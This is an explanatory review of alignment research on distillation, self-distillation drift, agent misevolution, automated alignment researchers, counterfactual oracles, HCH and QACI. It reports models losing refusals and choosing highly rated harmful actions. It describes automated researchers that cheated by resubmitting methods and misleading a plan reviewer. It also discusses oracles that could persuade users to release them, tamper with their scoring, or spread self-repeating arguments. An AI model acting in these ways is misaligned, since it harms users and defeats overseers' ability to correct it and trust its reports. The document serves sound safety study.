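Christiano hoped that an agent trained on an overseer's ratings, rather than on her answers, would not reproduce her failures. In a similar setup, described in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a student model write its own responses to harmless requests. A misaligned teacher supplied only the probability that it would have chosen each word or word fragment. The student still became misaligned, and more strongly than a student trained to copy the teacher's text. Having a student write its own training text therefore does not by itself protect it from a teacher's misalignment. Ordinary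 ratings might not have the same effect, because a single rating for a whole answer contains far less information than a probability for each word.

How much of this applies to amplification depends on who writes the training text. A person shares no weights with the agent she trains, so her own quirks presumably can't pass to it by this route. But if she passes on text from the agent she consults, or if developers replace her with a model that imitates her, then one model is effectively training another, and both probably come from the same original model. The single-agent version that Christiano expected developers to prefer is the worst case, because the same weights generate the text and are trained on it throughout. Developers could build each agent on a different base model, but they would need a supply of unrelated models that are all strong enough.

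A student does not always inherit its teacher's good behaviour. *DART* (2026) trained a student on a teacher's reasoning about when a case calls for treating demographic groups differently. The student learned the reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper suggests that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge while losing limits that the teacher never states. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also found a gap in safety between teachers and students, and a larger or more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. An overseer who would never forge a signature may give thousands of good answers without being asked to forge one, so a successor trained on those answers may not learn to refuse.

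### Students that outgrow their teachers

A student can also end up better than its teacher. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The students often became more accurate than their teachers. The researchers also tried to bridge a large gap in capability with a chain of intermediate models, each labelling data for the next. This resembles rounds of distillation without amplification.

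Later theory explains when this should work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. For example, if the teacher's error is 10 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 3, the student's error is at most 7. A student trained for too long stops disagreeing and copies the teacher's mistakes, so the teacher's quality still limits the result.

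Christiano's overseer is supposed to be stronger than the agent she trains, so this research matters to him mainly if consultation adds less ability than he hoped. The research also concerns accuracy. A student that ignores its teacher's mistakes falls back on what it already knew, which helps with factual questions. On questions of conduct, it would fall back on its own tendencies, which could be worse than the teacher's.

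### Several generations in a row

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a long series of distillations. The same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher sees a request followed by a short remark, such as "Excellent", while the student sees only the request. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, and after each update the changed model becomes the next teacher.

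The starting models refused or safely answered all 20 harmful requests in the training set. After training, compliance on 440 other harmful questions rose from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. When the remark was "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same. Replacing the fixed remark with comments from a simulated user, who praised the model's early refusals, still raised Qwen3's compliance from 31% to as much as 64%.

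Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the remark slightly changes the odds of the first few words of an answer, and that each repetition builds on the last. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model complies with 1% of harmful requests and each round multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.2. After 25 rounds it would comply with about half of them, and after 40 with about 94%, although no single round would add more than 5 percentage points. Developers who compared each model only with its predecessor might accept every step, but they would see the drift if they also compared each one with the original.

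The researchers took the headline numbers from the point in training when harmful compliance was highest, leaving out models that had begun to produce nonsense. Random harmless requests did not cause the problem, but a deliberate search found harmless requests that did, raising Qwen3's harmful compliance to 83%. Larger models drifted further than smaller ones. The set-up has no counterpart to H, who would see the answers and could object to them.

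Studies of models rewarded for getting better at a task also find a loss of safety, but a smaller one. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, followed three small models through 500 steps of training on problems that the models largely set themselves. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70–75% at the end. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, and then it levelled off. In the error-growth calculation for amplification, by contrast, failures multiply every round.

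Agents can change in this way without any training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a programming agent spend three rounds writing down strategies from its own past work on ordinary software tasks. When the agent had these notes, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

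Another of their experiments shows a risk of combining copies. An automatic search improved a group's performance on coding tasks by having it make three independent attempts and merge them into one answer, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The merging step tended to favor the most detailed attempt, which was sometimes the most harmful.

Refusal is an awkward measure of whether a system is benign, because a user who asks for harmful code wants it, and a model that supplies it is not malign in Christiano's sense. These studies measure the loss of a disposition that developers deliberately gave the model. That still bears on the induction, because if a model can lose its refusals without anyone intending it, it might also lose the disposition to keep a user informed.

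Shao and colleagues also found something closer to malign behaviour. They gave leading models records of past cases, including which actions had earned good ratings, and then a new case in which a highly rated action would hurt someone. A medical agent whose soothing replies had scored well told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the highly rated but harmful action in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the records. In a 100-round simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily until about round 60, so an overseer who tested it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. It then received a high rating for an unjustified refund, and offered refunds freely from then on.

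Some of this harm would have occurred without learning, so *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that learn from experience with unchanged ones, over 3,435 attempts each. The learning agents had 1,105 safety failures (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for the unchanged ones. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), agents that saved useful skills for later did more harm on malicious tasks in 17 of 21 settings. Replacing the malicious tasks in their experience with harmless ones cut harm in new sessions from 13.1% to 1.5% and left the agents about as useful.

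### Training that puts things right

Training can also improve a successor. Askin and colleagues misaligned models with bad advice on a narrow topic, then trained them on good answers. Good answers on almost any topic brought misaligned behaviour close to zero, as did training with an aligned teacher. In *EOPSA* (2026), a model trained on the predictions of a more safety-conscious version of itself became safer than that teacher by step 200. The training used only the parts of the teacher's reasoning about intent and risk.

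Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the damage instead. They identified the internal features that cause a model to refuse, less than 2% of the total, and penalised any training step that changed them. They report that this preserved refusals better than a reward for safe behaviour, with little loss of ability. But developers would have to know which features to protect, and Liu and colleagues found theirs by looking at refusals, which are easy to recognise. Shao and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, which was less effective. When they told the programming agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

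The most ambitious favourable evidence comes from a study in which AI agents did the repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These agents worked on ten faults that small public models already had, including deception, flattery and a tendency to obey instructions hidden in documents.

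Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour, and shared their results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and about three-quarters of their methods used the faulty model's own output. A separate program scored the results and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

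Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was inflated by being the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In an early study that comes closer to Christiano's chain, the researchers had a weaker model align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training in good behaviour but lacked most of what Anthropic normally provides. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising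 for that audit, so the score is weaker evidence about faults outside it. The researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and in 8 it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. However, Opus 4.8 ran both the agents and the reviewer, so the reviewer could share the agents' blind spots.

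The work succeeded on faults that people already had good tests for, but a chain of successors would also need protection from faults that nobody has thought to test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a plan in which each agent helps to align the next. It warns that even if none of the agents is scheming, they could produce a convincing argument that the next system is safe, containing a systematic error that neither they nor people notice.

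Comparisons of commercial models from one release to the next show no clear trend. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) attacked eight releases from four model families with harmful requests. In the newer models, the attack success rate rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude remained the least harmful family overall, and Pixtral the most harmful. The study measured harmful output, and companies change many things between releases, so the results don't show how much of a model's behavior was taken over from its predecessor.

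## Oracles that predict what a human would have answered

Distillation trains an agent to match its overseer's answers. If the overseer reads the agent's answer before writing her own, the agent can score well by persuading her instead of predicting her. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the counterfactual oracle, which is meant to remove the reward for persuasion by scoring the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get its highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one answer would persuade its users to let it out.

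### A score that counts only when nobody reads

Suppose a firm asks the oracle how much profit a company will make next quarter. After the oracle answers, a random device decides whether to erase the answer, say with a probability of 1%. If it doesn't erase the answer, the system gives the oracle zero reward and shuts it down before the users read the answer. If it does, nobody reads the answer. Instead, an automatic program stores the number, waits for the real profit, and scores the oracle on how close it came.

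Let F be the true profit, o the oracle's answer, and I(E) a quantity that is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I(E) × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its honest expectation. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule. The oracle's best answer is therefore the profit it expects if nobody reads the forecast. A message that tricks readers into releasing it earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there are readers.

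Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies whose profits partly followed the published forecasts. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, publishing one changed its profit to 70% of 6 plus 60% of the number predicted. An oracle scored on published forecasts could be exactly right by predicting 10.5, because publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is not rewarded for this and learns to predict 6. Its error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the others, because publishing a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8.

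Readers therefore get a forecast of what would happen if they never saw it, which is what they need from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If the oracle predicts that a dam will fail and the operators repair it, the oracle is not penalized for the wrong prediction. The same paper describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning.

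The design requires that nobody can manipulate the scoring program and that the oracle's reward covers a single episode. It also requires that users not put an erased question to a second oracle and read its answer, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. Rival firms could cause the same problem unintentionally. If two firms run separate oracles with independent 1% erasures, people will still read the other oracle's forecast in 99% of the episodes each oracle learns from.

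### A person consulted once in 100,000 decisions

The scoring program needs something to compare the oracle's answer with. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that there is no point in asking whether a medical treatment works unless somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Many important questions have no such test. For these, a team can read the question after an erasure, without seeing the oracle's answer, and write its own answer for the program to use in the comparison. The oracle is then predicting a counterfactual human's answer. Armstrong later ran a contest for the best questions to ask an oracle, and *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions for this design used it to automate or speed up difficult human work.

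Christiano had been developing a similar idea. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, records that the Future of Life Institute's website listed a recommended grant of $50,000 that year for his project "Counterfactual Human Oversight". His *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery. Before each decision, the system has a small chance, say 0.001%, of consulting a person. Otherwise it predicts what she would have said and acts on the prediction. A system that made a million decisions a day would consult her about ten times, so she could spend hours on each one. Christiano suggests that a group, or even a whole democracy, could take her place.

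Training works the same way in his *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers keep training the system on a random sample of the cases it meets, choosing each case only after the system has made its decision. If the system cannot predict which cases they will choose, the training cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well in training must also behave well on the other cases. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that this is a counterfactual oracle applied to predicting people.

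This helps with a weak point in Christiano's induction, that an agent may turn malign on inputs unlike its training data, but the guarantee is statistical. If a new situation triggers a harmful answer every time and the erasure rate is 1%, users will read an average of 99 such answers before the first erasure gives the developers a chance to correct the oracle. Dai likewise warns that an oracle could perform very badly, possibly malignly, while it adjusts to a change in its inputs.

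### Letting the person ask the oracle

An oracle of this kind can predict only what people could have found out, which may be too little. For example, if an engineer has one day after an erasure to work out how far a reservoir will rise in the worst flood of the next century, the oracle can predict only what the engineer could work out in that day.

In his entry to Armstrong's contest, Evan Hubinger proposed letting the person answering a question put subquestions to the oracle. She might ask how much rain could fall in three days and how fast a dam's spillway can drain the water. Each subquestion is a separate episode with its own chance of erasure. If the system erases the oracle's answer about rainfall, another person works it out by hand and may ask subquestions too. The oracle therefore learns to predict the answers of people who had its help, which makes it more useful to the next person.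 This process is called iterated amplification. Hubinger thought the objective had a good chance of being the right one, but he admitted that nothing guaranteed that the oracle would pursue it.

The human labour can stay cheap. Let p be the chance that the system erases an answer, b the number of subquestions a person asks, and C the expected number of human sessions per question. A session happens with probability p, and its b subquestions each need C further sessions on average, so

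C = p(1 + bC), which gives C = p / (1 − bp).

If p is 0.01 and b is 10, C is about 0.011. A million questions lead to about 10,000 sessions, in which people ask 100,000 subquestions. The system erases 1,000 of those, which leads to 1,000 more sessions, and the next levels add about 100, 10 and 1. The total is roughly 11,111 sessions, only 11% more than without subquestions.

The expected number of sessions per question rises steeply as bp approaches 1. With ten subquestions, erasing 5% of answers requires 0.1 sessions per question on average, and erasing 9% requires 0.9. At 10%, each session leads to one more on average, so the expected total is infinite. An overseer who consults the agent 1,000 times per question, as in the earlier failure-rate examples, would have to keep p below 0.1%.

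The chain of dependence can be far longer than any chain of people. The engineer relies on replies from an oracle that learned from people who relied on earlier replies, and so on back through training. With erasures at 1% and ten subquestions per session, a person works ten levels below an original question about once in a trillion questions. The scheme is practical because people hardly ever check more than one or two links by hand.

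### Answers that make the next one easier to predict

Erasure hides the oracle's main answer from the engineer, but she reads its replies to her subquestions. Dai asked Hubinger whether the oracle might shape those replies to make her final answer easier to predict.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the oracle could reduce its error by misleading her. If it replies honestly, her estimate of the flood level is hard to guess, and the oracle's squared error on it averages 100. If it misleads her into thinking that the level will not rise at all, she writes zero, and the error is 0. The misleading reply would add a squared error of 400 on the subquestion, but only if the system erases that reply, which happens 1% of the time, so the expected increase is 4. Her final answer is certain to count, because she is at work only if the system has already erased the oracle's main answer.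 An oracle that minimised its total expected error would therefore mislead her, since doing so adds 4 and removes 100.

Christiano answered that the oracle is supposed to do well on each question separately. When it answers a question about rainfall, only its score on that question matters, so making the engineer predictable wouldn't help it. If it were optimizing its performance across questions, developers would have a problem even without subquestions, because it could use one answer to get people to ask an easier question next. Armstrong gave Christiano $50 of the prize money for his critique of Hubinger's idea.

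Dai still distinguished questions asked in sequence from questions nested inside each other. He argued that if an oracle aims to do well on a fixed set of questions instead of the current one, influencing which question comes next would not make any question in that set easier, but a misleading answer to a subquestion could. He later accepted that this comparison assumed too much, because an oracle that escaped could give a later oracle a false history.

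Hubinger suggested scoring the main answer only if the system had erased all the replies to subquestions too. If the erasures are independent, the main answer to a question with ten subquestions would be scored about once in 10²² attempts. Developers could erase replies to subquestions more often, but Dai objected that people would then have to work through the whole tree by hand, and the tree grows exponentially. Hubinger also considered subtracting the average error on the other questions in the tree from the error on each answer, so that the errors would cancel out overall. But he noticed that the subtracted amount does not depend on the answer being scored, so gradient descent, the usual method of training a network by small adjustments that reduce its error, would produce the same oracle as before.

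Shorter replies might give the oracle fewer ways to mislead users. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its users consider safe, such as messages of at most five bits. They warn that two safe messages can combine into a dangerous one unless users finish scoring the first before they ask for the second. An engineer who reads ten five-bit replies receives 50 bits, enough to specify one of about 10¹⁵ messages.

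### What training would have to guarantee

Christiano's answer holds only if training produces an oracle that optimises only for the current episode. A commenter on Dai's post described an algorithm that looks at one episode at a time but doesn't produce such an oracle. The algorithm scrambles a network whenever it fails at its task and otherwise leaves it alone. In the long run, the surviving networks are those that arrange to succeed in future episodes as well. Christiano replied that most algorithms in use do not work this way and are known to optimise reward within an episode, at least roughly.

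Hubinger thought a far-sighted oracle could still emerge if it were simpler or easier for training to find. Dai expected gradient descent to correct this, since any effort the oracle put into future episodes should reduce its accuracy in the present one. Hubinger was less sure this would hold in real settings, where episodes are not cleanly separated and an answer can change later questions.

Alex Turner, another researcher, objected that the scoring program is a physical machine, which a clever enough oracle might tamper with. Dai first proposed aiming for an oracle that reduces the true distance between its answer and the human's, rather than the distance the program records. He then saw that the oracle could also do this by changing the human's answer. Developers would need an oracle that acts as if it had no influence over the human even when it does, which Dai called "a rather unnatural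 kind of agent". All of these oracles behave alike in any training episode without a chance to cheat, so developers cannot tell from the scores which one they have. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly concludes that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that they make the model blind to the consequences of its predictions.

Caring only about the current episode may not keep an oracle benign either. One forum user imagined an oracle that is asked about tomorrow's weather and suspects that other oracles exist. It might send a message that manipulates people into rewarding every oracle, assuming the others will do the same for it. The oracle would have this reason to manipulate people only if it treated its own choice as evidence of what similar systems will choose, rather than considering only what its answer would cause.

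Michaël Trazzi's *Problems with counterfactual oracles* raises the more practical worry that an oracle that learns only from rare erasures will learn slowly. While it is still trying answers more or less at random, it could produce a message that persuades its users to release it. They would probably read that message, because most answers are not erased. Another participant in the discussion put the chance of this close to zero, and developers could reduce it further by training the oracle on past cases before anyone reads its answers.

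Another criticism in the discussion is that giving zero reward for answers that people read could mistrain the oracle. If the score is minus the squared error, zero is a perfect score, so a learning algorithm that took every reward as feedback would treat the 99 in 100 answers that people read as perfect, whatever their content. Developers can avoid this by not updating the oracle after episodes in which people read the answer.

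### Whether plain imitation would do as well

An oracle scored on matching people's answers is very close to an ordinary imitator. Dai discussed this with a researcher who had proposed an imitator that asks for human help when it expects to learn most from it, instead of at random. The researcher did not see what the oracle offered beyond ordinary sequence prediction. Dai was interested in letting the imitated people query a more general oracle to test possible actions. The researcher had no objection, since those people could have a computer that ran another predictor.

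The researcher is right that erasure, as a way to collect training data, adds nothing to what the people could do. But it keeps them from seeing the oracle's answer before they write their own, and it makes the training cases a fair sample of the cases the oracle meets. An imitator trained once on a fixed collection of human answers already has the first advantage, but its training cases stop being a fair sample if its users' questions change.

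Both designs also copy human weaknesses, a concern Dai shared in the exchange under *Just Imitate Humans?*. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitating humans in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, but their defence does not automatically cover Hubinger's oracle, which imitates a human who has been reading the output of earlier oracles.

Dai suggested leaving out the subquestions and having the oracle predict what a few people would write after thinking by themselves for a long time. If each session took one person a year and only 0.001% of questions led to a session, 100,000 questions would require about one year of work, and no earlier answer would influence that person.

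But a longer session leaves more time for something to go wrong before the answer is scored. Dai warns that a hostile AI or government might control the oracle's training signal by then. An oracle that foresaw this could give its users an answer that served the hostile party. He also worries that a rough prediction of a person might describe someone who seems human but has different values. Day-long sessions would reduce the risk of a takeover before scoring, but the engineer would then need subquestions again.

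### A misled human as the standard

For a single question, erasure does what Armstrong and O'Rourke designed it to do. The oracle gains nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast or from a main answer that manipulates its readers, as long as training has produced an oracle that optimises only for that score. The protection does not extend to the replies the engineer reads during her session.

A commenter on Hubinger's entry imagined an oracle that answers every question with a convincing argument that the reader should write down this same argument. The engineer asks about rainfall, is convinced by the argument, and submits it as her answer about the flood. The oracle's erased answer was the same argument, so the two match perfectly. If the system also erases a reply to one of her subquestions, the person who answers it by hand consults the oracle too and produces another perfect match.

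The oracle in this example does not choose any answer to help with another question. Once the engineer has read the argument, the oracle is accurate when it predicts that she will repeat it, so training will not correct the pattern. Christiano's reply to Dai removes a reason for the oracle to start the pattern, but does not fix it once it exists. The oracle might even be benign by Christiano's definition.

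Such a message could also spread by accident. Let x be the share of the oracle's replies that contain it and c the chance that a person who sees it submits it as her answer. If the oracle gives each kind of answer as often as people do, the share after the next round of training is

c × (1 − (1 − x)ᵇ).

With ten subquestions and c at 0.5, a message that starts in one reply in 10,000 reaches about 23% of replies after five rounds and 46% after six. A rare message spreads whenever c is above 1/b, where b is the number of subquestions. That threshold is 0.1 here and 0.001 for an overseer who asks 1,000 subquestions. An oracle that always gave the single most likely answer would suppress a rare message but repeat a common one every time.

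Once earlier answers have misled the engineer, nobody else is in a position to notice, because her answer is the standard and the program measures only how far the oracle's answer was from hers. Christiano wrote of a single overseer that, with a strong enough predictor, any remaining failure would also have happened under real human oversight. That is still true here, but the human overseer is an engineer who has already been misled.

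Developers could pay other people to review one in ten of the 11,111 sessions held per million questions, which would add about 1,100 reviews. A reviewer who read the oracle's replies might be convinced by the same argument, and one who did not would have to work out the flood level in a day without help, which the engineer could not do.

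## Goals defined by a human's hypothetical answers

If an oracle repeats a misled engineer's flood estimate, its users can still get a second opinion before they build the dam. Some proposals remove that check by defining an AI's goal as whatever a counterfactual human would conclude after thinking carefully, and having the AI act on that conclusion directly. They differ in how they give the human extra thinking time. Christiano's earliest version simulates one person with a vast computer, HCH divides the work among copies of the person, and a later proposal called QACI replays a single day many times.

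### One person with a vast computer

The general approach is called indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Indirect decision theory*, from Christiano's blog on AI control, defines the utility of a possible world w as

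U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. Today she might think mainly about cost and electricity. If she had a thousand years and a computer that could model every family and species in the valley, she might reach a different answer, and the AI should act on that answer by choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody has fully settled what "expected" means when an AI reasons about its own actions, and Christiano argues that people can delegate that question to AI too.

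*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned this idea into a precise goal. It imagines a simulated person with enormous computing power and as much time as she wants. She may improve her own mind or bring in simulated colleagues. Eventually she defines a number that depends on what happens in the real world, and the AI tries to make that number as large as possible. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, but he claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

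One commenter described the arrangement as a trade. The AI controls the real world but cares only about a number inside the simulation. The simulated people control only that number, but they care about the real world, so each side can give the other what it wants. But the AI would also prefer a number that is easy to raise. If the simulated people try to predict what the AI will do, their choice depends on its choice, and the AI might exploit this even though it cannot message them.

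Another participant in the discussion suggested that the simulated people should begin by ignoring the AI completely, taking no input from it and running no copy of it. This reverses the usual idea of an AI box, since the purpose is to keep the AI out. Others expected the simulated people to relax this rule once they understood enough theory to do so safely, though they would have to judge for themselves when that was.

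### HCH as a standard of judgment

HCH replaces one person's thousand years with many short sessions by copies of that person. Christiano offered it as a definition of a human's enlightened judgment but left some choices open. One reader observed that HCH is a family of systems, with one member for every choice of person and of time per copy. If copies who work for an hour would flood the valley and copies who work for a day would not, the definition does not specify which answer counts.

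Repeated amplification gives almost the same result. Christiano writes ∅ for the agent that outputs nothing and ∅⁺ for its amplified version, which is H with ordinary tools. ∅⁺⁺ is H with help from copies of ∅⁺, so it too consists only of people and the rule for consulting them. The same is true after any number of rounds. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence approaches a fixed point, Ω, which another round would leave unchanged. Nobody could compute Ω, but a short description of H's role is enough to define it.

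Ω has an advantage over HCH as a goal because more than one machine can fit HCH's definition. A commenter imagined a machine with one "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into giving the same answer. He also imagined one that is irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Both machines fit the definition if H believes what the machine tells him and repeats it.

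The earlier model of a message spreading among an oracle's answers shows how this happens. With ten subquestions and a 50% chance that a reader repeats the message, the share of answers containing it remains unchanged if it starts at either 0 or about 50%. A process that begins with ∅ stays at 0 unless somebody writes the message. Taking Ω as the goal therefore excludes solutions in which the message has no origin, but not those in which H's copies would invent it themselves.

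HCH also has a weak and a strong form. In weak HCH, each copy answers one question and then stops. In strong HCH, copies can hold longer conversations and send one another references to particular copies. A copy who needs to understand the valley's geology can then question the copy who studied it instead of relying on a summary. This should make the group more capable, but it also lets a copy with a mistaken or harmful idea influence many more copies.

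Ω may be unable to do some tasks. Christiano suggests looking for such tasks and then asking whether people can sensibly define good behaviour on them at all. Such a gap would limit what an oracle can answer, but an AI with Ω as its goal would have to act in cases where its standard of good action was unreliable.

### Replaying one day

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. Before the AI starts, a program fills a file with a gigabyte of random data, called the question, and shows it to the user, whom Leake calls Cindy. She takes up to a day to write a file in reply. The AI then starts, with the goal of maximising whatever utility function Cindy's reply would have contained if the random file had instead read "what should the utility function be?"

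The AI uses the two files to find the moment in history when Cindy was sitting at that computer, which it can do because a gigabyte of random data is very unlikely to occur twice. It then works out what she would have done with a different file. Her real reply need not contain anything useful, and the AI does not treat it as an example of her values.

In the hypothetical day, Cindy opens the file and finds readable text, so she knows she is in the hypothetical. A day is far too short to define human values, so instead of a utility function she can write a formula that means "run this day again with these notes as the question". The next Cindy has no memory of the first, but she reads the notes and adds to them. She could also ask for fifty separate lines of work on different prompts, followed by one that compares the results. The process stops when a Cindy returns a finished goal.

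Leake sees an advantage in having no AI in this process. Amplification needs a trained agent at every round, while each of Cindy's successors is Cindy herself on the same morning. People could have explained the idea before the industrial revolution as a way to send messages to their past selves.

Leake and Persson wrote the proposal as a mathematical formula that searches every possible universe for a pair of programs. The first program separates the question file from everything else in a complete state of the world. The second puts a different file in its place and rebuilds the world around it. The formula favours short, fast programs and rebuilt worlds that share as much of their past as possible with the original. A similar search finds Cindy's reply in the future of the rebuilt world. Each reply gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1, and one option is to average the scores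 over all the hypotheses.

An attacker elsewhere in the universe could copy the random file and lead the search to a fake Cindy. To prevent this, Leake and Persson select the matches closest in time, and they add large records of the real world to help the AI locate itself. They also look only for replies that carry a signature calculated from the reply and the substituted question. The signature is 2³¹ bits long, about 268 megabytes, which they felt should be enough.

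One objection is that the altered day is a very strange event, in which a random process happens to produce readable English. Later questions contain more and more elaborate notes, so they require even stranger events. Leake accepted that the formula might pick out the wrong counterfactual, but not that the counterfactual was undefined.

Another problem arises if Cindy can reply with a formula that refers to the procedure itself. If she answers a yes-or-no question with "the opposite of whatever this procedure returns for this question", no result is consistent. A commenter thought the best fix would be a series of levels, each able to refer only to the levels below it.

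There is no clear evidence that anyone is still developing QACI. In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced an organisation of the same name, which hoped to do the research that others were buying time for by restraining AI. Leake later spoke of publishing "QACI 2" somewhat soon, a simpler version that would identify the user as whatever was interacting with the AI's computer. It appears not to have been published, and there is no sign of public work on the proposal in 2025 or 2026. Some work may have continued out of public view, since Orthogonal considered unlisted posts a reasonable default.

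### When the answer is the goal

A mistake in Cindy's final reply is more dangerous than a mistake in an oracle's answer because the AI acts on her reply. Suppose that a false argument gets into her notes and she concludes that the people in the valley do not matter. The AI might discover that the argument is false, but its goal is defined by what she would have concluded, so it would have no reason to change course unless she had told it to in her reply.

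No real event can reveal the error either, because nobody will ever live through Cindy's thousandth day, so the AI's developers have nothing to compare with its prediction. By contrast, an oracle that forecasts profits eventually receives the actual profit figure, and Hubinger's oracle, which learns from people who consult it, must still match a real person's answer in about one case in a hundred.

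Small risks therefore accumulate along the chain. If each step has a probability p of irreversibly corrupting the notes, the notes are still sound after n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of steps | Sound if p is 1 in 10,000 | Sound if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 90.5% |

Ten thousand one-day steps are about 27 years of work for one person, which is not long to solve a problem that has occupied a whole research field. The calculation would be too pessimistic if later Cindys repaired earlier mistakes, as Christiano hopes corrigible systems will. However, Cindy knows about earlier days only from the notes, and a convincing false claim would look like progress to her.

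Some corruption is accidental. A reader of Leake's proposal imagined Cindy being hit by a truck before she replied, or dropping her coffee on the keyboard and accidentally typing a valid formula. Leake suggested giving a thousand Cindys slightly different versions of each question and filtering out missing or garbled replies, which should work well against accidents. With only three Cindys and a majority vote, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident falls to about 3 in 100 million per step, which adds up to 0.03% over 10,000 steps.

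A vote helps much less when the same thing would mislead every copy of Cindy. This could happen in three ways. Her reading or long isolation may change her. The copies may together start a search that none of them understands. Or the mathematics used to predict her may give weight to hypotheses that are trying to deceive it.

### A person changed by the task

Ideal conditions for thinking might be bad for the person living in them. One critic of indirect normativity suggested that social pressure among simulated people could go wrong, or that they could become "very twisted" in ways nobody can foresee. He concluded that their verdict cannot define human values, because people can already describe how it might be mistaken. This refutes the claim that the verdict is right by definition, but the verdict could still be a better guide than anything developers could write down themselves.

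The proposals expose the person to different dangers. Christiano's simulated thinker might spend centuries without meeting a living person. Cindy starts each day in the same state, so loneliness cannot build up in her, but she has to trust notes that change from day to day.

She may also act differently even if her values stay the same. A commenter on a paper about HCH objected to the claim that a group modelled on an honest person would never manipulate anyone, arguing that someone who would not normally do a thing might do it if she had a trillion dollars. Someone who has unlimited copies of herself and is choosing a powerful AI's goal is in an even less familiar position than that.

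Defenders of these proposals answer that a careful person would expect such dangers and take her time. Leake points out that real developers can complete only a limited number of rounds before somebody builds a dangerous AI, whereas Cindy has no competitors. She could spend the first hundred days on rules for handling notes. A gigabyte holds about a billion characters, enough for 10,000 daily entries of 100,000 characters each, so she could keep a detailed daily record and check parts of it at random.

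But precautions take time, and each extra day adds risk, so going slowly helps only if it reduces the daily risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the chain. If they double the chain from 10,000 to 20,000 days and cut the daily risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the chance that the notes stay sound rises from 37% to 82%. If they double the chain but cut the daily risk by only a third, the chance falls from 37% to 26%.

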